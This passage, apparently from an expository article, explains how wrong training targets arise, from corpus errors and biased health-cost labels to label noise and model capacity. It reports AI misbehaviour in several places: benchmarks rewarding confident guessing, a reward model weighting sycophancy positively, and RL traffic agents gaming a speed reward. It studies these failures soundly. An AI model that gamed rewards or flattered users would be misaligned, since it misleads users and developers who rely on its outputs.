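Imitation implies that, as models grow, their share of true answers approaches the share in the corpus after the same kind of prompt, so truthfulness need not fall with size. A small model that is right 45 per cent of the time will get worse if the corpus is right 30 per cent of the time, and better if the corpus is right 70 per cent. Both the early decline and the later improvement are compatible with imitation, so neither trend alone is good evidence about the training target. A direct test would compare each model's share of true answers with the corpus's share.

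In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain a different kind of error, which would occur even if the corpus contained no mistakes. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when writing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn, so if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to calibrated models that answer every question, and they stress that a model can avoid these errors by saying that it does not know.

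When a language model gives a false birthday, the cause is mostly finite-sample error. If the corpus has no errors, the training target never gives a false birthday, and neither would a model that had seen every birthday often enough. But the training loss also affects what a model does when it has not learned a birthday. People who write about someone's birthday usually give the date and rarely say they don't know it, so the model lowers its loss by spreading its probability over possible dates.

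Evaluation then encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is target misspecification, because developers want to discourage confident errors, but these benchmarks penalise them no more than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

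### Why lower loss has still made models more useful

Lower training loss has brought broad improvements in translation, programming and factual knowledge, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the training target is wrong. Henighan and colleagues took image models of increasing size and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving smoothly with size even after the original loss had nearly levelled off, which suggests that the last small reductions in loss can carry a lot of useful information.

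The 70/30 example explains much of this. As a model moves from 50/50 to 70/30, its loss falls and its answers improve. The two goals conflict only once the model is as accurate as the corpus, and early models were far less accurate than that on most subjects. Current models may still gain a good deal from imitation on difficult topics. Past gains are therefore weak evidence of what happens near the training target.

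A model that imitates its training text better can also benefit more from a later change of target. It must tell textbooks from gossip to predict both well, and further training can then favour the textbook's answers. GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA fit this account, since most of the improvement came after pretraining.

Developers can check whether a particular kind of error comes from the training target. They collect questions with independently verified answers, estimate how often the text after similar prompts in the corpus gives the correct answer, and sample many answers from pretrained models of several sizes. If the models' share of correct answers levels off near the corpus's share while the training loss keeps falling, the models are probably reproducing errors in the corpus. If larger models keep improving but remain below the corpus's share, more capacity or data should help.

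## Measure the error in the recorded outcome

Developers can look up the correct answer to a trivia question, but not how much care a patient needs or how many offences a person has committed. They have only a record, such as medical bills or arrests, and must work out how far it departs from the actual outcome. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have worked with imperfect surveys and official records for decades. They treat error in the recorded outcome separately from the error of fitting the wrong kind of curve.

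### Testing for the wrong kind of curve

Econometricians call this kind of class misspecification, such as fitting a straight line to a curve, functional-form misspecification. James Ramsey published the best-known test for it, RESET (the regression equation specification error test), in 1969. The analyst fits the straight-line model, adds the squares and perhaps the cubes of its predictions as extra inputs, and refits it. If the average outcome follows a straight line, the extra inputs improve the fit only by chance. An F-test compares the fit of the two models and checks whether the improvement is too large for chance to explain.

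In the earlier example, the raters' labels averaged x² + 0.5x and the best straight line was 1/3 + 0.5x. The square of that line is 1/9 + x/3 + x²/4, which contains an x² term, so adding the square to the model lets it match the average labels exactly. With a reasonable amount of data, the test would reject the straight line.

A random forest or a neural network can fit a curve of any shape given enough data, so developers who use flexible regression need the test less. In the example, switching to quadratics removes the misfit that RESET detects, but the raters' slant remains.

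### How outcome error changes a linear model

Let e be the recorded outcome minus the true one, so that Y = Y* + e. With one input, the least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Since covariances add,

Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = Cov(X, Y*)/Var(X) + Cov(X, e)/Var(X)

The slope for the recorded outcome is therefore the slope for the true outcome plus the slope from regressing the error on the input. With several inputs, the same is true of each coefficient.

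If the error is uncorrelated with the inputs, the extra term is zero and the coefficients are unbiased. They are less precise, but a larger sample makes up for that. If the error is correlated with the inputs, the coefficients shift by the regression of the error on the inputs, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong numbers. The raters' error was 0.5x, so it changed the best slope from 0 to 0.5. (Error in an input behaves differently. Even when it is random, it shrinks the slope towards zero.)

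Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, separate error that depends on the inputs from error that depends on the true outcome. Suppose a regression of the error on both gives coefficients α for the inputs and γ for the true outcome. If the true outcome would have given coefficients β, the recorded outcome gives

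(1 + γ)β + α

For example, if medical bills capture 80 per cent of every patient's need, γ = −0.2 and α = 0. Every coefficient shrinks by a fifth, but the model still ranks patients in the same order. If bills capture a smaller share of need for one group than for another, the order can change.

Mikhaeil and colleagues also show that the mean squared error on the true outcome rises by at least the average squared shift in the predictions. In the raters' example, this minimum is 0.083, and the straight line's error rises by exactly that much when it is trained on slanted labels instead of correct ones.

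### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is yes or no, even random mistakes bias the estimates. A mistake can only turn a true yes into a no, or a true no into a yes, so the error is negatively correlated with the true outcome. Let r₀ be the share of true noes that the data record as yes, and r₁ the share of true yeses that they record as no. If these rates are the same for everyone,

P(Y = 1 | x) = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁) × P(Y* = 1 | x)

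With r₀ = 0.05 and r₁ = 0.20, a person with a true probability of 10 per cent has a recorded probability of 12.5 per cent, and a person with a true probability of 50 per cent has a recorded probability of 42.5 per cent. The difference between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. Their order doesn't change, and such noise can also leave the best yes-or-no classification unchanged, but it will mislead anyone who uses the probabilities themselves.

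Jerry Hausman, Jason Abrevaya and Fiona Scott-Morton showed in 1998 that probit and logit, the standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, give wrong coefficients even with unlimited data if the analyst ignores misclassified outcomes. One of their remedies estimates the error rates and the coefficients together from the recorded data, but the analyst has to assume a shape for the true probabilities. A probit curve runs from 0 to 1, so if the recorded probabilities level off at 5 and 80 per cent, then probably 5 per cent of true noes were recorded as yes and 20 per cent of true yeses as no. Without that assumption, the records could be correct and the true probabilities could range only from 5 to 80 per cent.

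### Why the recorded data cannot reveal the error

Without assumptions about the true outcome, no test that uses only X and Y can detect that Y is the wrong outcome. The developers would have the same data if the raters were right and the severity of a reading averaged x² + 0.5x, or if severity were x² and the raters added a slant of 0.5x. Any test computed from that data, including RESET, cross-validation and the loss on a held-out test set, would therefore give the same result in both cases. The same argument works for any other candidate for the true outcome, because the difference between Y and that candidate can count as the error.

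Developers can test the labels once they know something about Y* from another source. If they believe that readings equally far above and below normal are equally serious, they should expect the labels at 0.5 and −0.5 to have the same average, and a difference would indicate the slant. But if that belief is false, the test will reject good labels.

### Predicting strokes and medical costs

In medicine, the record often depends on who sees a doctor. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used data on 177,825 emergency visits to predict which patients would soon have a stroke. An earlier stroke was a strong predictor, but so were accidental injuries, screening for colon cancer and sinusitis. The hospital records a stroke only if the patient has symptoms, decides to seek care and gets the right tests and diagnosis. People who see a doctor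 about their sinuses are probably more likely to have their strokes recorded. A model trained on these records predicts a mixture of stroke risk and use of medical care, and using it to allocate tests may give more to people who already get plenty.

Two years later, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured such an error in a commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm predicted a patient's medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those between the 55th and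 97th.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than White patients with the same score.

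This is because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in medicine, and how doctors treat Black patients.

Suppose one group receives 70 per cent of the spending that others receive for equal need. If an accurate cost model predicts the same cost for a patient in that group and a patient outside it, the first patient needs about 43 per cent more care than the second (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

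The study's averages are close to this example. White patients averaged 1.20 active conditions and $7,540 in costs, or about $6,280 per condition. Black patients averaged 1.90 conditions and $8,442, or about $4,440 per condition. The ratio of 0.71 would imply that Black patients had 41 per cent more illness at equal cost. The measured difference at the 97th percentile was smaller, partly because healthy people also have medical bills, so costs are not proportional to the number of conditions.

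### What changed when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The next table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent of risk.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
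| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar on the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A team choosing between them by how accurately they predict cost would pick the one that selects the fewest Black patients.

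When the study simulated removing the bias, the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, a larger figure that people often quote. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. It used patients' actual illness in the year being predicted, which no algorithm would have as input, so 46.5 per cent is not an estimate of what a new label would achieve.

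The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Keeping the inputs and training process but changing the label to one that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Since the type of model did not change, this is good evidence that the fault lay mostly in the training target.

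Doctors had corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of the hospital's programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients at each score who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a recorded outcome, because a condition counts only if it has been diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may still understate their illness. The programme's purpose is to help patients, which also requires knowing who would benefit. The hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

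Decisions based on a model can also change the error in the recorded outcome. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the health-cost data, using high cost as a yes-or-no proxy for high medical need. The proxy had a false-positive rate of 37 per cent and a false-negative rate of 39 per cent among patients outside the programme. Among patients in it, the rates were 64 and 13 per cent, perhaps because closer supervision produces more bills. By the formula above, a patient with a 50 per cent chance of high need has a 49 per cent chance of high cost outside the programme and about a 76 per cent chance inside it. This difference hardly affected the overall results, because only 1.3 per cent of the observations in the original study came from enrolled patients, but it would matter more in a larger programme that retrains its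 model on its own records.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

In the coin example, giving the model the labeller's signal improved its predictions of the labels and worsened its predictions of the coin. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives a condition under which an extra input always worsens predictions of the true outcome. Suppose the prediction is linear in a new input, Z, and that among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z correlates positively with the recorded outcome and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out lowers the mean squared error on the true outcome.

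The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives where there are more police has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

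To see the size of the effect, suppose each person has a fixed level of offending, with a variance of 4 across people, and the level of policing where they live has a variance of 1. Arrests in any year equal offending plus policing plus chance, and chance also has a variance of 1. The three are independent and measured from their averages. The model predicts next year's arrests from last year's.

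| Prediction | Mean squared error on arrests | Mean squared error on offending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 × past arrests | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 × past arrests + 0.2 × policing | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 × (past arrests − policing) | 2.80 | 0.80 |

Training on arrests with both inputs gives the middle row, which has the lowest error on arrests. Leaving out policing reduces the error on offending from 1.80 to 1.50. Using policing to correct the arrest record reduces it further, to 0.80, although this prediction would rank last on a test set of arrests. Mikhaeil and colleagues also point out that modelling the measurement can do better than dropping the input.

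Adding an input does harm if its coefficients for the true and recorded outcomes have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match. In a linear model, the input helps only if its coefficient for the true outcome has the same sign as its coefficient for the recorded outcome and is more than half as large. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by noise that is independent of all the inputs, the ordinary advice holds and extra inputs can't worsen the best prediction.

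Applying the condition to real data requires assumptions about the true outcome, which is usually the thing nobody has recorded. The paper tested it on 25,918 felony arrests by simulating offending under a range of assumptions. Omitting the neighbourhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than similar people elsewhere, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. For the health-cost data, a measure of later illness was available. A cost model with 128 inputs describing current health found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year than one with 150 inputs, which added past costs and demographic details. This was true for every size of programme tested. (The data were a synthetic copy that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy.)

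### What each remedy assumes

Since the recorded data can't reveal the error, every correction needs information from elsewhere.

| Remedy | Information needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Validation sample | The true outcome for some cases | The sample represents the rest, and the better measure is correct |
| Several proxies | Different records of the same outcome | The errors in the records are unrelated to one another |
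| Known error rates | False-positive and false-negative rates | The rates apply to these people, at every input |
| Sensitivity bounds | A plausible range for the error | The actual error lies within the range |

With a validation sample, developers can regress the error on the inputs and subtract the fitted error from the model they fitted to all the data. This may take fewer cases than training a new model, because the error can be simpler than the outcome. In the raters' example, the intended function is a curve but the error is a straight line. If individual labels also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, developers could use about 400 trusted measurements to estimate the error's slope of 0.5 to within roughly 0.05. Even a smaller sample can help them decide which inputs to include.

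The sample should be random, or at least selected with known probabilities. If a hospital carefully examines only the patients its model rates as high-risk, it learns nothing about the errors among the rest. The better measure can also have faults. *How accurate are self reported diagnoses* compares the answers of older people in an English survey with hospital records. More than half of those with a hospital diagnosis of heart attack, stroke or cancer in the previous two years did not report it. Half of those who reported cancer or a heart attack, and two-thirds of those who reported a stroke, had no matching hospital record. But the records cover only inpatient stays, so some of these people may have received treatment elsewhere.

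A correction needs the false-positive rate, which can be much lower than the share of reports that are false. Suppose 2 per cent of respondents had a heart attack and half of them report it, while another 1 per cent of respondents report one that never happened. Half of the reports are then false, but the false-positive rate is only about 1 per cent, because the false reports come from the 98 per cent who had no heart attack. The false-negative rate is 50 per cent, so the factor 1 − r₀ − r₁ is about 0.49, and differences in risk between groups would appear about half their true size.

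If no trusted measure exists, several imperfect ones may be enough. Suppose three records each reflect the true outcome with some strength, λ₁, λ₂ or λ₃, plus errors that are unrelated to one another. If the true outcome has a variance of 1, the covariance between any two records is the product of their strengths, so

λ₁² = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) × Cov(Y₁, Y₃) ÷ Cov(Y₂, Y₃)

With covariances of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, this gives λ₁ = 0.7. The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated. If difficulty in getting care lowers both the first and second records and raises their covariance to 0.52, the estimate of λ₁ rises to about 0.78. The first record then looks like a better measure of health than it is, because it shares a source of error with the second. Three covariances are just enough to determine three strengths, so they can't also be used to detect this mistake.

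*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to the health-cost data. Adjusting the cost prediction for race only slightly reduced the difference in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score. A model that treated health as a hidden cause of costs, chronic conditions and other measures largely removed the difference. This is encouraging, but chronic conditions were among the measures used to define health, so the test was not fully independent. The model also assumed linear relationships.

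For yes-or-no outcomes with known error rates, developers can correct the loss itself. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty for a prediction if the answer is yes and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is no. The corrected penalties are

- for a recorded yes, [(1 − r₀)ℓ₁ − r₁ℓ₀] ÷ (1 − r₀ − r₁)
- for a recorded no, [(1 − r₁)ℓ₀ − r₀ℓ₁] ÷ (1 − r₀ − r₁)

Averaged over the recording mistakes, the corrected penalties equal the penalty on the true outcome, so minimising them gives the target that correct labels would have given. The correction also increases sensitivity to noise. With the cost proxy's overall error rates of 37 and 38 per cent, the divisor is 0.25, which multiplies any sampling error in the recorded probabilities by four. The standard version also assumes the same error rates at every input. That assumption fails when bills understate need for one group, and developers would then need rates for each group. Guerdan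 and colleagues extend the method to error rates that depend on the decision, such as enrolment in a programme. They estimate unknown rates from cases where the true probability is known. For example, if a certain kind of patient never has the disease, the share of such patients with a recorded diagnosis is the false-positive rate.

Mikhaeil and colleagues model diabetes as a hidden level of severity that leads to a diagnosis once it passes a threshold, with a higher threshold for people without health insurance. The survey data can't determine the thresholds, so they set them using public-health research on how common diabetes is, and assume that nobody is falsely diagnosed. When outside research gives only a rough figure, developers can repeat the analysis over a range of values. In the spending example, suppose a patient from the underserved group has a predicted cost of $8,000 and another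 patient $10,000. The first has the greater need if the group receives less than 80 per cent of the usual spending for equal need. A team confident that the figure is between 60 and 75 per cent can therefore rank the two patients, but a team that can only narrow it to between 70 and 90 per cent can't.

### Outcomes labelled by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to create the recorded outcome, such as a label for whether a social-media post is toxic. The model's mistakes depend on the text, and the inputs researchers want to study often do too. Researchers therefore can't safely treat the error as random noise, even if the labels are accurate on average.

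In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models of the time led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and labels from small models did so for about one in two. *Large Language Models* (2025), by Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, argues that researchers who use a model's labels to estimate a quantity need at least some validation data to assess or correct errors in those labels.

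The correction works the same way for a language model's labels as for any other recorded outcome. Suppose a model marks 12 per cent of 100,000 posts as toxic. In a random sample of 1,000 of those posts that people also label, the model marks 13 per cent as toxic and people mark 10 per cent. The model's rate is 3 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9 per cent.

How much the model's labels add depends on how often they agree with people's. If the two disagree on 9 per cent of posts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.95 points, the same as the 1,000 human labels give alone, so the 100,000 machine labels add no precision. If they disagree on only 2 per cent and the model's rate is 1 point too high, the standard error falls to about 0.46 points. Achieving that with human labels alone would take about four times as many of them.

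## Predict whether more capacity will narrow or widen the gap

A team with imperfect labels may have to decide whether to train a larger model before it can get better labels. A larger model class doesn't change the training target. But people often use a model's output only to make a decision, such as whether to order a medical test. If a wrong target still leads to the right decision, extra capacity helps. In other cases, a small model class happens to be unable to fit the mistakes in the labels, and extra capacity lets the model learn them.

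### A wrong loss that gives the right decisions

A yes-or-no classifier outputs a score s and answers yes if the score is positive. Developers usually want it to make as few mistakes as possible, but minimising mistakes directly is computationally intractable for many model classes, so they minimise a smoother penalty called a surrogate loss. One example is logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), where the label y is 1 for yes and −1 for no. It penalises correct answers given with low confidence, which the developers don't count as mistakes.

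*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when this substitution is harmless. Let η be the probability of yes at a given input, so the best answer is yes when η is above 0.5. A loss is classification-calibrated if, at every η other than 0.5, restricting the score to the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected loss. Logistic loss meets this condition. At η = 0.7, for example, the lowest expected loss is 0.611, but it rises to 0.693 if the score must be zero or below.

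For logistic loss, Bartlett and colleagues' main theorem implies that a classifier's extra error rate is at most the square root of twice its extra loss in nats. If the loss is 0.005 nats above its minimum, the error rate is at most 10 percentage points above its own minimum. Both minimums are over all functions, because Bartlett and colleagues set aside the limits of the model class to study the surrogate alone. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) points out that calibration over all functions gives no information about a smaller class. In a small class, the function with the lowest logistic loss may make many more mistakes than another function in that class.

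### Four examples that defeat a linear model

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) gives a dataset of four examples on which this happens. Two of the examples are identical, and the correct label is always yes. The model's score is a weighted sum of two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A model that uses only the first input gets every example right.

Suppose each label now has a 20 per cent chance of being flipped. This is called symmetric label noise because yeses and noes are equally likely to flip. The best prediction for every example is then a 0.8 probability of yes. With one choice of the dataset's scale, minimising the logistic loss gives weights of about 1.64 and 2.60 and the following results.

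| Example | Copies | Inputs | Best prediction | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Puller | 1 | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Penalizer | 2 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The model predicts no for both penalizers, so it is wrong on half the data. To give the penalizers a probability of 0.8 using the first input alone, it would need a weight of about 28 on that input. The large-margin example would then get a score of 28 and a very large loss whenever its label flipped. The total loss is lowest when the first weight stays small and the model relies on the second, which raises the puller's score but lowers the penalizers' scores.

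Long and Servedio proved that a dataset of this kind exists for every noise rate between 0 and 50 per cent and for a broad family of convex losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, showed that the linear model class was the decisive weakness, although many readers of the earlier result had concluded that noise defeats convex losses. On the same data, with the same losses, their algorithm learns the best predictor at any of these noise rates if it builds decision trees or several other kinds of model. They also caution against blaming the class alone, because the failure requires a particular combination of loss, algorithm and class.

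In this example, adding a constant to the score would be enough, because the model could then output 0.8 everywhere. The failure would return if the data also included mirror-image examples whose correct label is no. Developers can also change the loss. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proposed the unhinged loss, 1 − ys, for which symmetric noise doesn't change the best classifier in any class. A model trained with this loss and a limit on the size of its weights gets all four examples right.

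They also showed that very strong regularization pushes logistic loss and similar losses towards the same solution, so an even more restricted linear model can succeed here. Long and Servedio had proved that no fixed limit on the weights works for every dataset, so the limit has to suit the data. Immunity to noise doesn't guarantee good answers, since squared loss is also immune but misclassifies the penalizers in these four examples whether or not labels are flipped.

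### When flipped labels move the threshold

If the model class is rich enough, the effect of flipped labels depends on whether they move the point where the recorded probability of a yes crosses 0.5. If the true probability is η, flipping 20 per cent of the yeses and 20 per cent of the noes makes the recorded probability 0.2 + 0.6η. Flipping 40 per cent of the yeses and none of the noes makes it 0.6η.

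| True probability of yes | Recorded, 20% flipped both ways | Recorded, 40% of yeses flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

In the middle column, the recorded probability is above 0.5 exactly when the true one is, so a model that reaches its training target always makes the right decision. In the last column, a model that reaches its target answers yes only when the true probability exceeds about 0.83 (0.5/0.6), so it would answer no for someone with a 70 per cent chance of having a disease. Extra capacity only makes the model match this wrong threshold more closely.

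Symmetric noise still slows learning. A case with a true probability of 0.6 is 0.1 above the threshold, but only 0.06 above it after the flips, so telling which side it is on takes about 2.8 times as many examples. The tolerance can be much greater with more than two categories. If there are ten categories and flipped labels are spread evenly over the other nine, the most likely category stays the same until 90 per cent of the labels have flipped. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks approach the best classifier under such noise as the data grow, even if the noise rate is unknown.

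One-sided noise is often easy to repair because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) observes that only the decision threshold is hard to find. Here the developers would answer yes whenever the recorded probability exceeds 0.3. If they only need a ranking, they don't have to know the error rates. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows this for a common measure of ranking, the chance that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case.

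In general, the training target must still determine the decision that matters, by a rule the developers know. For a ranking, the target only has to rise whenever the true quantity rises. For a yes-or-no decision, the developers also need the threshold, and to report a probability they need the full formula for converting the target to the true probability. The condition fails when two cases with the same target value call for different decisions. For example, if doctors miss 40 per cent of the cases of a disease in one group and none in another, a recorded probability of 0.42 means a true probability of 0.7 in the first group and 0.42 in the second, so no single threshold on the recorded probability is right for both groups.

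### When a small class leaves out the label error

Extra capacity can also be directly harmful. Suppose the intended function is 0.5x and the labels average 0.5x + x² − 1/3, with x uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The label error, x² − 1/3, averages zero and is uncorrelated with x, so a straight line can't fit any of it.

| Model class | Best function in the class | Squared distance to the average label | Squared distance to the intended function |
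|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.172 | 0.083 |
| Straight line | 0.5x | 0.089 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.5x + x² − 1/3 | 0 | 0.089 |

The straight line recovers the intended function exactly because the error from its limited model class cancels the error in the labels. The quadratic removes the model-class error, so it reproduces the label error in full. It would still score better than the straight line on a test set with the same kind of labels.

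Under squared loss there is a simple rule for such cases. It applies to classes made of weighted sums of fixed functions, with unlimited data. Let e be the label error, g − f*, and let Pf be the member of the class closest to a function f. The best model in the class is then Pf* + Pe, and its squared distance to the intended function is

‖f* − Pf*‖² + ‖Pe‖²

where ‖f‖² is the average of f² over the inputs. The first term is the part of the intended function that the class can't express, and the second is the part of the label error that it can. A larger class shrinks the first and may increase the second. It therefore narrows the gap if it adds more of the intended function than of the label error. Moving from constants to lines adds 0.083 of the intended function and none of the error. Moving from lines to quadratics adds 0.089 of the error and nothing else. In the raters' example, where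 the slant was 0.5x, the quadratic helped because the straight line had already absorbed the whole slant.

This formula isn't exact for neural networks, but it shows why a team needs to know something about both functions before relying on a small class. How well a small class protects against label error also depends on where the readings lie. Between 0 and 1, a straight line can fit much of the label error, so the best line has an error of 0.083, almost as large as the quadratic's 0.089.

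### A reward model that cannot express a bias

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a restriction of this kind in a reward model for chatbots. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty. A language model scores each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the items in their experiments and fitted the weights to rankings of answers.

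One experiment asked a chatbot to recommend a person either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers biased the preference labels by flipping, with some probability, each label that went against the gender stereotype. They then trained chatbots on the answers that each reward model scored highest. With standard neural reward models, more bias in the labels led to substantially more stereotyped recommendations, and the effect spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations barely changed.

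The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but no item for which group benefits. A weight on that item can penalise unequal treatment, but it can't directly favour a stereotyped recommendation over its opposite. The model class therefore can't represent most of the label error, although the model could learn some of it through other items that correlate with stereotyped answers.

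The model class does not protect against errors it can express. The rubric includes an item for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so the reward model could learn to reward it. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings by Gemma, a Google model, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. A neural reward model might well have learned the same error, but here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty, which made the trained chatbots much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

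The gender test was favourable because the rubric's design already excluded the bias the researchers added. A restricted class also leaves out any desirable behaviour that nobody wrote into the rubric. The chatbots learned from a fixed set of candidate answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would hold for a system that searches harder for high scores.

### Stopping early and learning from weaker models

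Developers can restrict a large network by stopping its training early. Studies of image classifiers before 2025 often found that networks fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. In 2019, Mingchen Li, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Samet Oymak proved that this happens when the data form well-separated clusters and wrong labels are a minority. Random mistakes have no pattern, so fitting them takes longer. A systematic error is a pattern, and a network may learn it as quickly as the truth. Early stopping doesn't fix the limits of a small model class either. Long and Servedio proved that for any fixed number of training rounds, the linear model still fails on some version of their dataset.

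The best-known case of a large model doing better than its labels is weak-to-strong generalization. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 as a way to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained a large language model on labels produced by a smaller one. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, became clearly more accurate than the smaller model. With an extra loss term that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's accuracy on language tasks. The gains were much smaller for reward models.

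GPT-4 did better because pretraining had already taught it a good deal about the tasks and because the training didn't push it all the way to its target. That target was the small model, mistakes included, because both models received the same text. The result therefore isn't evidence that capacity corrects a wrong target. Burns and colleagues found that students could start to overfit the supervisor's errors as training went on.

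Later theory supports this explanation. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024 that, under squared loss, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount of disagreement that remains between them. Their result assumes that the student's class is convex and contains the intended function. In the straight-line example above, the labels were 0.089 from the intended function, the line stayed 0.089 from the labels, and the line's own error was zero. A student flexible enough to copy its supervisor is not guaranteed to improve on it. In 2025, Marko Medvedev and colleagues showed that early stopping lets a simple network outperform a smaller one that labels its data, but that the improvement has limits.

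A larger pretrained model may learn the intended task better because it learned more in pretraining, even though its extra flexibility also makes it better at reproducing the supervisor's errors. The net effect depends on how long developers train it and on whether the supervisor's errors are easy to predict.

### More capable agents and wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, so it can find mistakes in the reward that no fixed set of examples contains. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the effect of capability by training agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic response, with rewards that were wrong in nine different ways. They varied the agents' capability, including network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the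 wrong reward and less of the true one.

In one traffic simulation, the developers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones learned to hold up the merging cars, which kept the highway traffic moving fast. In some settings, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain level of capability, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

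### Errors in automatic checkers

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example against an answer key or by running unit tests on code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency.

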